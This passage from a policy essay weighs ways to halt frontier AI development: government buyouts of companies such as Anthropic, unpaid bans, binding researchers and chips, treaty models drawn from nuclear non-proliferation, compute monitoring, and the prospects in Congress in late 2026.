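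The department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Neither Anthropic's statement nor the press accounts mention any payment. At the company's later summer rate, its total sales over nineteen days would be about $3.5 billion, but its loss must have been much smaller, since the order covered two models and customers could switch to the others.

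The order shows how quickly the American government can stop the sale of a model without paying. It is much weaker evidence about halting development, because Anthropic could go on training. It also shows the risk of a halt that costs the government nothing, since an official who had to find even $50 million a day for compensation would have had reason to check the evidence before signing and to finish the review sooner.

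OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes both restrictions as ending within weeks through informal negotiation, and cites legal scholars who think regulating this way is less transparent, accountable and stable than regulating by statute. A company that can negotiate an end to a halt in three weeks has little need for compensation, but the people who wanted the halt can't rely on it.

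### Who would carry on

Some people who fear AI want a leading developer to stop for good without being paid, and to announce that its product is too dangerous for anyone to build. They hope the shock would push governments and rivals to act. Sceptics answer that much of the public would see the announcement as a loss-making business's excuse for closing. A buyout would make stopping easier but would take away much of the announcement's force, because the warning would be more convincing from a company giving up $2 trillion than from one that had just received $2 trillion for its shares.

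Anthropic does not intend to be that company. Thezvi reads its prospectus as a promise to admit outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. The prospectus also presents AI that improves AI as the core of the business and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic's unpaid delay of the next Claude model by about six weeks is consistent with this, since such a short delay costs little and barely changes the race.

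If a government bought Anthropic and closed it, its roughly 5,300 employees would still know how to build frontier models. California, where both Anthropic and OpenAI are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, but it does allow people who sell their shares in a business to agree not to compete with it. A buyout could therefore bind researchers who sold shares as part of the deal, at least for a time. The buyer could also pay employees directly to stay out of frontier AI. At $1 million a year each, this would cost $5.3 billion a year for all of them, a small fraction of the price of the shares. But some employees would refuse, and people outside the company would train as AI researchers in the hope of a similar offer.

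If a buyout closed Anthropic, its former researchers would need chips to start a new company, and the closure would free up Anthropic's. The suppliers of those chips would want a new customer, and the researchers' company would be an obvious one. An effective buyout therefore has to deal with the chips as well as the company.

Already published models are even harder to deal with. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep a copy, so no owner could sell a promise that it will disappear. Outsiders can also copy some of the abilities of private models. Musser describes distillation, in which an outsider trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers for far less money. If a company closed but its last models stayed on sale, newcomers could distill them. A pause like the one in the Sanders bill would forbid people in the United States to fine-tune large open models, but inspectors would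 struggle to detect anyone doing it on a few rented machines.

The usual objection to an American halt is that China might continue. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* accepts that Chinese companies already build AI systems near the frontier, so if only the United States paused, the danger might come from Chinese models instead. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. Both can be right, because a company that depends on copying slows down when the leader stops but need not stop itself, and a longer halt gives it more reason to do its own research. If so, an American halt would allow time for negotiations but would probably not last without a deal.

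### Payments between states

Arms control offers a model of such a deal. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an exchange. States with nuclear weapons kept them, while other states agreed not to acquire any and, as a kind of compensation, could use nuclear power. The treaty supports sharing civil nuclear technology and requires inspections to check that nobody diverts it to weapons.

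Unlike a lump-sum buyout, the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives states that forgo nuclear weapons continuing access to civil nuclear technology, which suppliers can withhold from a state that cheats. But civil nuclear help teaches people skills that are also useful for weapons, and the treaty doesn't bind states that stay out. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and all acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined and then left.

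*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews similar proposals for AI, which would attract signatories by pooling money and talent in an international research project and by sharing the benefits of AI. A joint project would have the same weakness as nuclear help, but to a greater degree, because the better its models became, the closer it would come to building what the treaty was meant to prevent.

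Article I of a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), contains a different inducement. Parties would not develop superintelligence or allow anyone in their territory to do so. Only parties could own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A state that joined could keep its AI industry, subject to inspection, while a state that stayed out would be expected to have none. Parties would also promise to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against superintelligence development elsewhere.

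Excluding outsiders costs the members much less than paying them, but it works only if the members control the supply. Scher thinks they nearly do, since he estimates that about three factories worldwide make the processors at the centre of AI chips, so inspectors could record every new chip as it leaves. Large data centres are easy to find because a single H100, a common AI chip, uses about as much power as an average home. The draft he describes would cover anyone with more than the equivalent of eight H100s, which together cost $200,000 to $300,000. Countries would move such chips into facilities that an international agency could monitor.

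Companies could keep some of their income under that draft. One version Scher describes would ban large training runs but allow inference and small experiments. Chip owners could still rent out their machines, so stopping would cost them less than a complete shutdown would, and any compensation would be lower.

The draft's safeguards against entry are stronger for hardware than for research. Even so, inspectors might miss small data centres. Technicians would have to limit the connections between groups of chips so that nobody could combine them for a large training run, and Scher is unsure this would work if people get better at training across scattered machines. He would also ban research into better algorithms, because progress could continue under a ban on compute alone, but he admits that the research ban looks hard to verify. The draft provides for whistleblowers and for inspections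 at another country's request. Scher also discusses sanctions against states that break the rules, and even destroying their infrastructure.

Scher also gives a reason why governments might not need to be paid. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill the people who built it along with everyone else. A state that believed this would gain by stopping even without payment, just as the companies in Gan's model gain from a common slowdown, but a skeptical state would think it was giving up an enormous prize. The governments least worried about the danger would therefore need the largest inducements, and they are also the most likely to cheat.

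### Buyouts and their rivals

| Policy | Fairness | Speed | Political prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyout | Taxpayers pay investors who knew of the danger; suppliers and staff may get nothing | Slow if officials must agree on a price first | Companies may consent, but Congress has to find the money |
| Unpaid ban | Developers bear the cost of a risk they created | Days by order, much longer by statute | Companies, their investors and the president would resist |
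| Liability and insurance | Developers pay for harm they cause, if anyone survives to claim | Courts act only after the harm | Easier to pass, but weakest against the worst risk |
| Agreed pacing | Companies share the delay | Quick if a few leaders agree | A company that is ahead has reason to refuse |

The political obstacles differ most. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that incoming committee leaders are already resisting a special panel on AI to protect their own powers. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House if every member votes and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favor, a ban would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. AP expects some Republican support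 for AI regulation, but Donald Trump objects to anything that might hold the industry back, and a buyout would also need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

AI companies could agree to slow down without a new law, but antitrust law normally forbids rivals from limiting competition by agreeing to hold back their products. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) treats this as a real risk for companies that respond to Amodei's call to slow down. Congress could remove that risk with an exemption. So far the companies have signed only September's voluntary accord with Trump, which relies mainly on auditors to assess safety.

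A paid pause might appeal to President Trump more than an unpaid ban. According to AP, he regards AI as an engine for the stock market. An unpaid ban would hit share prices hardest, while a one-year pause with compensation would cost shareholders much less. The earlier estimate of $315 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI is an upper limit if both keep selling their existing models. But Trump would have to ask taxpayers to protect investors who had bought shares in companies that warned them about this danger.
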